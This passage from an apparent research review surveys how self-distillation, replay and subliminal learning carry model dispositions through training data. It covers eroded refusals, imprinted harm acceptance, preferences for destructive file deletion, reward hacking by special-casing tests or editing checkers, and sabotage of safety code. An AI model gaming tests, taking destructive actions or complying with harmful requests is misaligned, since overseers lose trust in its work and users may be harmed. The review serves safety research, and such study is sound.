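Compliance in Phi-4 reached 89% with "I like Owls". Training on the student's own text had a smaller effect, but compliance still rose to 47–57% with "Excellent", and to 73% in Qwen3 with "I like Owls". Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the cue "Do not help with my request" as a control, and it reduced harmful behaviour or left it about the same.

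These figures come from the worst point in training, which is not necessarily where a developer would stop. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discarded checkpoints that produced too much broken text, then chose the one with the highest combined score for harmful behaviour on held-out questions. Still, with one prompt per update, the Phi-4 result took only 80 updates and the Qwen3 result 120.

SORRY-Bench measures whether a model complies, and some of the answers would be of little use. For example, Qwen3's guide to killing a polar bear recommended a broadsword and a helmet made from a wolf's skull. But scores on StrongREJECT, which rates how harmful an answer is, also rose sharply.

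To make the feedback more realistic, they replaced the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user. In the on-policy version, the user praised each answer and accepted refusals. In the off-policy version, the user said before the answer that they preferred clear or useful explanations. Qwen3's compliance rose from 31% to as much as 55% on-policy and 64% off-policy. The on-policy user was instructed to give only positive feedback, so once the model began to comply, the user praised that too. This praise could have reinforced the change, but it can't explain how the change began, since the first answers were all refusals.

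### Harmless prompts and larger models

In preliminary tests, training on randomly chosen harmless prompts didn't make the models more compliant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then searched for harmless prompts that would. They estimated whether an update on each candidate would make harmful answers more likely relative to refusals. They trained only on the highest-scoring prompts and recalculated the scores as the model changed. Compliance reached 53% on-policy and 83% off-policy in Qwen3, and 70% with both methods in Phi-4.

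The search used answers from a model that had already lost its refusals, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary dataset would have the same effect. But avoiding high-scoring prompts didn't reliably prevent the effect. Training on the 20 lowest-scoring prompts slightly reduced Qwen3's compliance but raised Phi-4's from 26% to 47% on-policy and 55% off-policy, so the null result for random prompts may be less reassuring for Phi-4.

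Mixing harmless prompts with harmful ones only partly protected the models. When 15 of the 20 prompts were harmless, off-policy training still raised compliance to 71.7% in Qwen3 and 89.6% in Phi-4. On-policy training reduced compliance to 14.0% in Qwen3 but raised it to 74.9% in Phi-4.

The effect of off-policy training with "Excellent" grew with model size across six Qwen3 models. Compliance fell in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 points in the largest (32 billion). Smaller models started out more compliant, which left less room for an increase. Larger models also respond more strongly to extra context, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues think strengthens the training signal. Shenfeld and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why SDFT helps larger models more.

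### How a small shift could grow

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens and that recursion amplifies the change. They found that the trained model differed from the original mostly at the start of its answers. Qi and colleagues had earlier argued that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens, so a small change there could undo a refusal.

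Updating the teacher can compound a small effect into a large one. Suppose a model begins an answer with something other than a refusal 1% of the time, and a cue raises the log-odds of doing so by 0.1. A student that matches a frozen teacher ends at 1.1%. If the teacher instead takes on the student's weights after each round, and the cue adds another 0.1 each time, the rate passes 50% after 46 rounds.

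This explains how a small shift could grow, but not why it would grow towards compliance. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues added "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the prompt of an untrained model, compliance stayed about the same or fell. The cue might have weakened particular refusal openings without making harmful answers more likely at first, but they haven't established this. One way to test the explanation would be to leave the first few tokens out of the loss, as Shenfeld and colleagues did to remove stray phrases.

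Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that freezing the teacher did protect refusal, with no rise in compliance. Compliance also did not rise when they fine-tuned the models directly on the 20 safe answers the teacher had first written. They didn't test a teacher that follows the student slowly, like the one in SDFT, so the safest update rate remains unknown. A developer making a safety edit may face a tradeoff, because a frozen teacher can hold back the correction, as in base-9 arithmetic, while one that changes too freely can lose a disposition the developer wanted to keep.

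Ordinary capability tests may not reveal that loss. The models that had become highly compliant with harmful requests did as well as before on school mathematics and on IFEval, which tests instruction following. IFEval is also one of the six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used to show that SDFT preserves older abilities. Their scores are good evidence that the model kept those abilities, but they can't show whether it still refused harmful requests or whether any unwanted dispositions survived.

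## Traits carried by outputs that do not mention them

A developer who wanted to remove flattery could limit replay to subjects where flattery rarely appears, such as arithmetic. Research on *subliminal learning* suggests that this precaution may not be enough. Cloud and colleagues, who named the effect in 2025, gave a language model a trait and had it write text that didn't mention the trait. When they trained a second copy of the model on that text, it often acquired the trait too.

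In their main experiment, the text consisted of number sequences. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four steps:

1. Tell the teacher that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
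3. Fine-tune the student, which is the same model without the instruction about the animal, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Training it on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher raised this to 50.4% with one choice of settings, but other settings gave much higher or lower rates. Training on numbers from a dolphin-loving teacher had no effect. Cloud and colleagues also used numbers, code and written reasoning to pass on misaligned behaviour. They found reliable transfer mainly when teacher and student had the same base model.

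### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. It assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, that the teacher has moved only slightly from them, and that the student takes one small training step. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a version for squared error in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*.

Let w be the shared starting weights and w + d the teacher's weights. The student trains to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, and J is the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. Because d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. One training step at learning rate η then moves the student by

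s = ηJᵀJd,

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

s · d = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

To first order, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. If the teacher acquired its trait by taking one small training step to reduce some loss, the student's step will usually lower that loss too, and cannot raise it, even though the student never trained on that loss.

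Self-generated replay always meets the condition of shared starting weights, because the model in training begins as the frozen copy. During a safety edit, the frozen copy stays at w while the model moves to w + e. A replay step then changes the weights by −ηJᵀJe, and its overlap with the edit is −η‖Je‖². To first order, replay can only pull the model back along the edit or have no effect on it, even if the replayed text has nothing to do with the disposition. The strength of the pull depends on Je, the amount by which the edit has changed the model's outputs on the replayed text. If removing flattery left every probability in the model's arithmetic answers unchanged, arithmetic replay would not resist the removal.

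The theorem covers only one training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied whole training runs in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeating another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments 100 times. They used a small classifier with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. Training the teacher on digits also changed its extra outputs, because all thirteen depend on the same hidden layers. The student started from the teacher's original weights and learned only to match the three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

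The weight changes needed to match the extra outputs were very slightly similar to those needed to learn the digits. Their cosine similarity was positive on 78% of training steps but averaged only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from each update, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well. A very weak effect can therefore produce a large change over about 300 steps if nothing opposes it, but in a safety edit the edit data would oppose it.

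Another experiment tested whether the transfer could be prevented by penalising the student for moving away from the original model's outputs. The penalty stayed at full strength for the first of five passes through the data, then gradually fell to zero. Accuracy still reached 49.0%. Replay is a similar anchor, so this result is some evidence that a model can change despite being anchored, at least if the anchor weakens during training.

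Ordinary outputs may transmit much less of a trait than extra outputs on noise. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a network to recognise digits and clothing, then trained a copy of it, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. A student that began as the original network learned to match the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. With convolutional networks, a common design for images, the student picked up almost none of the confusion. With a simpler network of four hidden units, it confused the two items 41% as often as the teacher did, and this share fell as the network got wider. Only the quantum networks, the paper's main subject, passed on nearly all of the confusion.

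Zhang and Chen attribute the differences to how much of the teacher's relevant change is visible in its digit outputs. By the same reasoning, replaying arithmetic would do little to preserve flattery in a model that handled arithmetic and flattery largely separately. It might do more in a model whose flattery was part of a general eagerness to please that also affected how it explained a sum.

### What the student learns from the numbers

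Text can be evidence of a trait without mentioning it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, compare the probability that a teacher gives to an answer y under an instruction that creates a bias, P_b(y), with the probability it gives under a neutral instruction, P_n(y). For answers sampled from the biased teacher, the average difference is

E[log P_b(y) − log P_n(y)] = KL(P_b‖P_n).

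This is positive unless the instruction leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. So the biased teacher's numbers are, on average, more likely under the bias than without it, and the student can fit them better by becoming more like the biased teacher.

Each answer contributes very little. For single answers, Liu and colleagues found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.27 between this difference and the effect of one training step on the answer. When they sorted the answers into ten groups and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation across groups was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging within a group removes noise, which accounts for some of the increase.

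Researchers disagree about which parts of the text matter. Zur and colleagues proposed that certain numbers and animal names are linked in the model's output layer, so raising the probability of "087" also raises that of "owl". Schrodi and colleagues showed that transfer persists without such linked tokens, and traced most of the signal to *divergence tokens*, the few positions where teachers with different biases would predict different next tokens. Excluding those positions from the training loss largely stopped the transfer.

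*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what changes inside the student. A *steering vector* is a fixed shift in a model's internal activations that changes its behaviour. The researchers found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like such a shift, and that the student learns a similar shift from the teacher's numbers. When they removed the shift from the teacher but kept the instruction, the numbers transmitted almost none of the preference. Preferences that the shift alone could not produce did not transfer either. If dispositions work this way, a constant tendency such as flattery would be more likely to affect unrelated replay than one that appears only in particular situations.

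The steering account may not cover every case. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that students learned the shift when the teacher's bias came from a steering vector but not when it came from an instruction, even though both kinds of student acquired the preference. But the two papers measured different shifts. Blank and colleagues used the shift that the instruction itself produced at the point where the answer begins. Hadley and Gultepe used one derived from requests to talk about each animal, and averaged the student's change over the whole answer.

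Hadley and Gultepe also added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student. This made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. Noise should weaken links that depend on meaning, such as a cat-loving model choosing nines because cats have nine lives, so the stronger transfer suggests that the numbers reflect accidental features of the particular weights. A human reader or a separate classifier would be unlikely to notice such features in replay.

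### LoRA, system prompts and different base models

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning in language models is an artefact of LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. The effect depended on the rank of those matrices, which limits how complex a change they can make. With the teacher model that favoured wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

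The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The rank-32 student had trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When Nief and colleagues tested it with no system prompt, the rate of wolf answers fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Replay generated under one system prompt might preserve a disposition mainly under that prompt, so a developer would need to test an edited model with the prompts customers use.

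Traits can transfer without LoRA in some models. The digit classifiers didn't use it, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer in Pythia-160M, a small language model, after training all its weights. Tang and colleagues also used plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found ineffective, but at a much higher learning rate than usual. Blank and colleagues agree with Nief and colleagues that the effect requires LoRA in the larger models they tested. A developer who trains all the weights of a large model, as many do, therefore has less reason to expect number-like replay to preserve a trait, though the evidence comes from only a few models and settings.

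Tang and colleagues also tested how much the teacher and student must have in common for a preference to transfer. They counted the runs in which a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student. This happened in 97% of runs where teacher and student were the same Pythia model, and in those runs the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the models shared initial weights but had read their pretraining data in a different order, the figures were 47% and 6.0 points. When the initial weights also differed, they were 19% and 0.8 points. Some transfer can therefore occur without shared weights, but the effect was by far the strongest between copies of the same trained model, as in self-generated replay.

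Some of the signal was in how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies with instruction-tuned models found that similar changes removed most of the effect, so no single account of the signal seems to fit every model.

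Longer and more meaningful text can pass a trait between model families. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama model to prefer deleting files and accounts, then had it plan 400 safe tasks. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "clean". A student from the same Llama model trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, up from 1.2% before training. A Qwen student trained on the Llama plans also became more destructive on average.

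The size of this effect is uncertain. Three training runs of the Llama student gave rates from 8.8% to 59.8%, and part of the increase came from the distillation format rather than the teacher's habit. Dang and colleagues also warn that filtering can itself create a signal across a dataset, which a reviewer checking examples one at a time could miss.

### Teachers that only score the text

A student model can acquire a teacher model's trait without training on any text the teacher generated. In Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the teachers were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct models trained to give harmful answers on one kind of task, such as medical advice. The students started from the original model. They trained on the teacher's sampled answers, on its full probabilities for those answers, or on-policy, where the teacher only scored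 tokens that the student had generated. The table gives the percentage of harmful but coherent answers after each kind of training. The original model's rate was 6.7% and the teachers' average was 83.3%.

| Training | Broad set of prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Full probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |

The prompts in the broad set asked for advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries on many subjects. Askin and colleagues used another model to remove misaligned answers from the teachers' responses, but subtly bad advice may have passed the filter. The mathematics results are therefore better evidence about replay on unrelated subjects. Students trained on the mathematics set gave harmful answers about four times as often as the original model, despite seeing more than six times as many examples per pass as students trained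 on the broad set.

Askin and colleagues also trained students to match the teacher's probabilities on the mathematics dataset's reference solutions instead of the teacher's own. These students gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% when the teacher had written the solutions. This supports the earlier concern that matching a frozen copy's probabilities can preserve unwanted dispositions even on clean, borrowed text.

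A model's next-token probabilities can contain more obvious traces of a trait than its text does. Tang and colleagues trained a Pythia teacher to favour bears and had students match its ten most likely next tokens at each position. Bear-related tokens appeared in the teacher's top ten more than a hundred times as often as in the original model's. Removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer of the preference to students but did not eliminate it. A developer who trains a model to match a frozen copy's probabilities could remove some unwanted tokens in the same way, if the disposition is associated with recognisable words.

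### Imprinting through correct science answers

The closest experiment to everyday replay used correct answers to science questions. In *Imprinting*, from October 2026, Tang and Yen created two versions of Qwen3-32B with opposite attitudes to harm. They trained each version to complete 22 unfinished statements, such as "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed. During training, they pushed each version's activations towards the opposite ending so that it had to learn its own ending robustly.

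The disposition was measured with ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. The harm-accepting version avoided harm in 24.9% of scenarios, compared with 50.6% for the original model and 56.3% for the harm-avoiding version. General-knowledge accuracy, instruction following and compliance with harmful requests did not change significantly.

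Next, these models answered science and general reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept the same roughly 7,000 questions for every teacher and used only correct answers. They trained three smaller models on the answers and repeated the procedure with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The table shows how often, in percent, each student avoided harm. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers.

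| Teacher family | Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 44.3 | 13.6 |
| | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
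| | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

With the Qwen3-32B teachers, the gap in Qwen2.5-7B was almost as large as the 31.4-point gap between the teachers. But Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B avoided harm slightly more often than before after training on the harm-accepting teacher's answers, and much more often after training on the original teacher's. The experiment shows that the choice of teacher matters, but not that correct answers from a harm-accepting model always make a student worse.

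The gaps of 27.7 and 23.5 points each come from a single training run. Two more runs per student gave gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 points for Granite-4.1-8B. The direction was the same in every run, but 27.7 and 23.5 are the largest of the three gaps for their respective students.

The Mistral results were much weaker, although the two Mistral teachers differed by 26.8 points, nearly as much as the two Qwen teachers did. Granite-4.1-8B showed almost no difference between them. Tang and Yen did not determine why, so a developer could not predict from a teacher's disposition alone how much of it would transfer.

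The students of the harm-accepting teacher did not consistently do worse on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which measure compliance with harmful requests, so tests of refusal would not have revealed the imprint. A developer using replay would have to test for the particular disposition the edit was meant to remove.

### Masking and rewriting the answers

Tang and Yen tested whether divergence tokens carried the imprint. These are the positions where the teacher that wrote the answer would have chosen the word that appears there, but the opposite teacher would have chosen a different one. They made up about 2% of the text. Tang and Yen then trained new students with these positions excluded from the loss, and control students with the same number of randomly chosen positions excluded.

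Leaving out the divergence tokens reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 points in Granite-4.1-8B. Leaving out random positions had little effect, with gaps of 27.1 and 26.1 points. Granite's 9.5-point gap is clearly smaller than the gap in any of its three ordinary runs. The Qwen result is less certain, because one of its ordinary runs had a gap of only 18.7 points.

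The most frequent divergence tokens were ordinary words, punctuation and mathematical symbols. The words that best distinguished the two teachers included "spread", "round" and "highlights" for the harm-accepting teacher, and "hold", "outcome" and "alone" for the harm-avoiding one. These words, or close forms of them, also appear in the endings that Tang and Yen trained the teachers to prefer, such as "round the risk down", so some of the signal may be vocabulary left over from that training. A disposition acquired in another way might leave different or fewer traces.

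Masking would also be hard to use in replay, because to find the divergence tokens, a developer needs a second version of the model with a different disposition. A developer who already had a good version might not need the edit. But a rough version could still be useful, such as the frozen copy with an instruction not to flatter.

Paraphrasing the answers did not remove the teachers' influence either. Tang and Yen had each of the three student models rewrite the teachers' answers in its own words, then trained all three students on each rewritten set. In all nine combinations, the student trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's rewritten answers still avoided harm more often. The gap was 26.5 points when Granite-4.1-8B rewrote the answers for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 3.7 points when Ministral-8B rewrote them for itself.

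Rewriting can add the rewriter's influence. When Ministral-8B rewrote the answers for Qwen2.5-7B, the student became less harm-avoiding than it was before training. This happened with all three teachers, including the harm-avoiding one. Ministral-8B was the least harm-avoiding of the three rewriters. A developer who used another model to clean replay data could introduce that model's dispositions without removing the old ones.

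On-policy training also produced an imprint, but a smaller one. The students wrote their own answers to the same questions, and the Qwen3-32B teachers only scored them. Averaged over three runs, the gap was 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite-4.1-8B. These runs also used one-tenth the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

### Safety training after the imprint

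Tang and Yen then tried to remove the imprint with three kinds of further training, which they applied to students of the harm-accepting teacher and, for comparison, to students of the original Qwen3-32B. Safety fine-tuning trained the students on 5,000 answers from a public safety dataset. General preference training taught them to favour the safer of two answers to the same prompt. Targeted preference training used invented workplace dilemmas like those in ManagerBench. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each student avoided harm.

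| Student | Later training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.6 | 31.0 | 14.6 |
| | Safety fine-tuning | 3.1 | 3.5 | −0.4 |
| | General preference | 52.1 | 39.3 | 12.8 |
| | Targeted preference | 54.0 | 38.9 | 15.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 44.7 | 28.1 | 16.6 |
| | Safety fine-tuning | 7.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| | General preference | 72.5 | 65.5 | 7.0 |
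| | Targeted preference | 62.6 | 55.0 | 7.6 |

Safety fine-tuning nearly eliminated the difference, but only by making all the students avoid harm far less often. It also lowered their accuracy on science questions and raised the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench to at least 60%, so overall it did much more damage than the imprint.

Preference training helped, but the two student models responded differently. After general preference training, the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student avoided harm far more often than the original teacher's student had before that training, although the harm-accepting teacher's influence was still measurable. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same training left the harm-accepting teacher's student with a harm-avoidance rate of 39.3%, below the 45.6% of the original teacher's student with no safety training.

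These interventions came after distillation, when the harm-accepting teacher's answers were no longer in the training data to counteract the correction. When a developer mixes replay with edit data, the model trains on both at once. A correction that left some of the imprint in Tang and Yen's experiment might leave more under those conditions, but they did not test this.

### When the student already has the disposition

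Most of these experiments test whether a trait passes from one model to another, rather than whether a model keeps a trait it already has. For a model that already has the trait, the equations for shared starting weights predict that any effect of innocuous replay will oppose the trait's removal, at least for small changes, but only experiments can measure how large that effect is.

Askin and colleagues also ran the reverse test, using an aligned teacher to train students that narrow fine-tuning had made harmful. On the broad set of ordinary prompts, all three training methods brought the rate of harmful answers back close to that of the original models. Training with an aligned teacher also reduced harmful behaviour when the text came from other sources, including mathematics, though by differing amounts.

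This shows that a teacher's outputs can undo a recent change in a student's disposition without addressing that change. If the teacher were a frozen copy with an unwanted disposition, and the recent change were a safety edit, the same process could undo the edit. But the effect would probably be weaker, for two reasons. Askin and colleagues stopped training on harmful answers before the aligned teacher took over, so nothing opposed the recovery. They also suggest that recovery was easy because the models had originally received extensive safety training. A shallow fault, such as one from a brief round of fine-tuning, might return less easily.

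Tang and Yen's experiment on mixing teachers roughly indicates how the share of replay might matter. They replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's science answers with answers from the original Qwen3-32B. Replacing half of them raised harm avoidance from 31.0% to 47.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 28.1% to 38.2% in Granite-4.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-7B, this removed the whole difference between the two teachers' effects. Edit data directly about harm would probably have more influence per example than science answers, so a modest share of innocuous replay might not prevent a well-designed edit from working.

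A developer could also counter the pull towards a trait during training. Liu and colleagues used the probabilities a student model assigned to a fixed set of test answers to measure how far it moved towards a known trait, and penalised movement outside a narrow range. In number-sequence training with a malicious teacher, the penalty cut malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the main task. In a safety edit, the developer would have to change the target, because keeping the model near its starting point would preserve the unwanted disposition. The penalty would cover only dispositions the developer already knew about.

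A small change to Tang and Yen's design would directly measure how much the source of innocuous replay affects the removal of an unwanted trait. Researchers could train the harm-accepting version of Qwen3-32B to avoid harm, mixing in correct science answers from either a frozen copy of that version or the harm-avoiding version. If the edit data, the questions and the amount of replay were the same, any difference in harm avoidance would show the effect of the replay's source.

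## Reusing model outputs in developers' training runs

Researchers deliberately created most of the traits in the subliminal learning experiments, but OpenAI found an unintended one in its own products, where its models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for one optional personality and suggests that training later models on earlier outputs helped it spread.

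### The goblins

OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch and "gremlin" 52% more often, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, making them nearly 80 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest. A third of all mentions came from responses without the personality.

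OpenAI then looked at the reward it had used to train the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common under that prompt during training, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion.

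OpenAI proposes that a feedback loop made this worse. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins. OpenAI reused model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the next model more likely to mention goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

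The audit is good evidence that the reward favoured creature words, and the parallel increase suggests that the habit spread beyond Nerdy during reinforcement learning. The contribution of the reused outputs is less certain. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, which is consistent with the feedback loop. However, its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have contributed directly. OpenAI did not report a comparison of models trained with and without the reused outputs, which would have separated the two effects.

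OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI gave no figures for a model trained on the filtered data, so we can't tell from its account how well the filter worked.

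### Replay that confines a habit

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced part of the goblin problem under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned two small models to mention goblins, always with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and then tested them under other system prompts. In a second version, they mixed into the training data answers that the original model had written with no added system prompt. They repeated both versions with reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating at a task. The models learned to write code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The table shows how often each model displayed the new habit, in percent.

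| Model | Habit | No replay, training prompt | No replay, other prompts | Replay, training prompt | Replay, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Goblins | 56.0 | 39.4 | 62.7 | 4.0 |
| | Reward hacking | 69.0 | 69.5 | 85.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Goblins | 60.1 | 50.5 | 64.7 | 5.4 |
| | Reward hacking | 87.9 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 25.0 |

Replay barely interfered with learning under the training prompt, but it largely stopped the habit from spreading, even to system prompts that appeared in neither the new data nor the replay. Matching the frozen model's full probabilities gave similar results. The system prompt probably served as a label, like the extra bits in Ans and Rousset's sums.

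The old behaviour was worth keeping in this experiment, but a safety edit would aim to replace it. Suppose a developer trained a goblin-prone model to avoid goblins under one system prompt, and replayed its old answers without that prompt. The model might then avoid goblins only under that prompt. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest that a developer should use the same range of system prompts for the edit data as for the replay.

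Zhao and colleagues also used a frozen copy to prevent cheating during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that it could fool by writing its own empty test. After ordinary training, it cheated on 42% to 55% of problems, depending on the system prompt. They then added a penalty for departing from the frozen copy's behaviour without an added system prompt. Cheating fell to at most 0.2%, while accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 44.2%, close to the 45.4% from ordinary training. The frozen copy had never cheated in these tests. If it had, the penalty would have discouraged cheating much less.

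### Removing the cheating and keeping the rest

Filtering out a model's faulty outputs may not fully prevent the fault from carrying over to a model trained on the rest. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that Claude models that had learned to cheat at coding tasks went on to sabotage safety-related code and cooperate with malicious users in unrelated tests. The researchers then removed the cheating episodes from a reinforcement-learning run and trained a model on the rest, but that model was still somewhat misaligned. Two possible explanations are subliminal learning and that some of the remaining episodes contained reasoning about cheating, even though the model hadn't gone on to cheat.

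Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, ran a smaller experiment that helps to separate these explanations. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Tell the model to pass the tests even if it must write a special case for the incorrect one. With this instruction, it cheated 28% of the time.
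2. Sample ten answers to each problem, select honest ones, and remove any remaining cheating. Manual checks caught two or three cases that the automatic judge had missed.
3. Fine-tune the model on the resulting 146 answers without the instruction to pass the tests.
4. Test it on new problems of the same kind.

The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original, even though every answer in its training data was honest. When Azarbal and colleagues kept the instruction in the training prompts, cheating fell. The difference came from training the model to answer ordinary prompts as if they included the instruction, much as in self-distillation from a prompted copy.

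Some of the written reasoning in the honest answers was suspicious. The model mentioned the tests in about half of the answers, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one of the tests was wrong in 20%. In one answer, it considered working around the incorrect test before deciding to write the correct code. Training on such answers could teach a model to think about cheating more often, and it might then sometimes cheat.

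To check for subliminal learning, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. In every model, leaving out the instruction during training led to more cheating than keeping it. Subliminal learning is usually much weaker between different base models, so it probably can't explain the whole effect. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers, so subliminal learning may still have contributed. Training on the code alone, with the reasoning removed, would be a more direct test.

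The results for models that already cheated often are more relevant to a safety edit. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini often cheated before training, and training on the filtered answers made them cheat less, even without the instruction. Whether filtered outputs increase or reduce a fault may therefore depend on how common it already is in the model. But these answers came from a different model that cheated less, so replaying answers from a model that cheats often might help less.

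Filtering worked much better in Khalifa, Khan and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* (2026). The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but the model could also edit the file that checked its solution. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 solutions, occasionally cheating when it couldn't find a correct one. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the check. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) were cheats.

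After training on these solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still rarely cheated, but during the reinforcement learning that followed, it learned to cheat on up to 96% of problems. It did not learn to cheat when it went straight to reinforcement learning. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating solution before the first stage and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero throughout. The model then solved about 78% of problems honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

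A developer who filtered only for passing solutions would have kept the successful cheats. Khalifa and colleagues could remove them all because arithmetic shows whether an expression equals its target, but few dispositions can be tested so exactly. Their teacher, o4-mini, cheated only occasionally and without being instructed to, whereas every answer in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment came from a model instructed to pass the tests at any cost.

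### Traits that survived filtering

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared production versions of two Gemini models with versions that had received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two sets of models behaved very similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusal and cheating. At least for Gemini, the fine-tuning data looked like a good place to remove faults, which gave Google a practical reason to study filters.

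Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines three of these faults:

- Negative emotion: the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
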